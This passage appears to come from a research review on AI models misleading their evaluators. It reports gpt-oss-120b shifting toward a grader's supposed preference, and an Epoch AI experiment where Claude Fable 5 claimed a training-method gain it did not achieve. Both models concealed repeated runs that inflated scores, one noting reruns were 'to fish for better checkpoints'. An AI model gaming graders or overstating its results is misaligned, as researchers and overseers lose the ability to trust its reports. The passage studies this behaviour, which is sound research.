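Gpt-oss-120b, which was used in the Confidence Game experiments, would be a natural model to test first. Højmark and colleagues found that its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points after training that rewarded it for cheating on tests.

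### Overstated research results

An AI can mislead in more ways when it reports on a long project than when it gives a single percentage. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 try to invent a better method for training language models, with 3,000 hours of GPU time each. After the researchers adjusted for running time and excluded ineligible improvements, Sol achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human method. Fable 5 achieved no improvement but claimed one.

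Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by luck. If a method's scores only vary randomly around the baseline, the best of five runs will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the baseline. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and only for some of its measures, while Sol did not mention them at all. Arieli and Stewart analyse this kind of hidden repetition. Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that these methods contributed little or drew on existing work.

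Both models recognised in their working notes that repeating the runs would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The models could therefore have avoided writing misleading reports, but the notes do not establish why they wrote them. Owen and Bye leave open whether the cause was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The experiment had no comparison in which the models gained nothing from a high score. Running the same project with a reward for an accurate account, whether or not the method worked, would show how much of the overstatement depends on the incentive.
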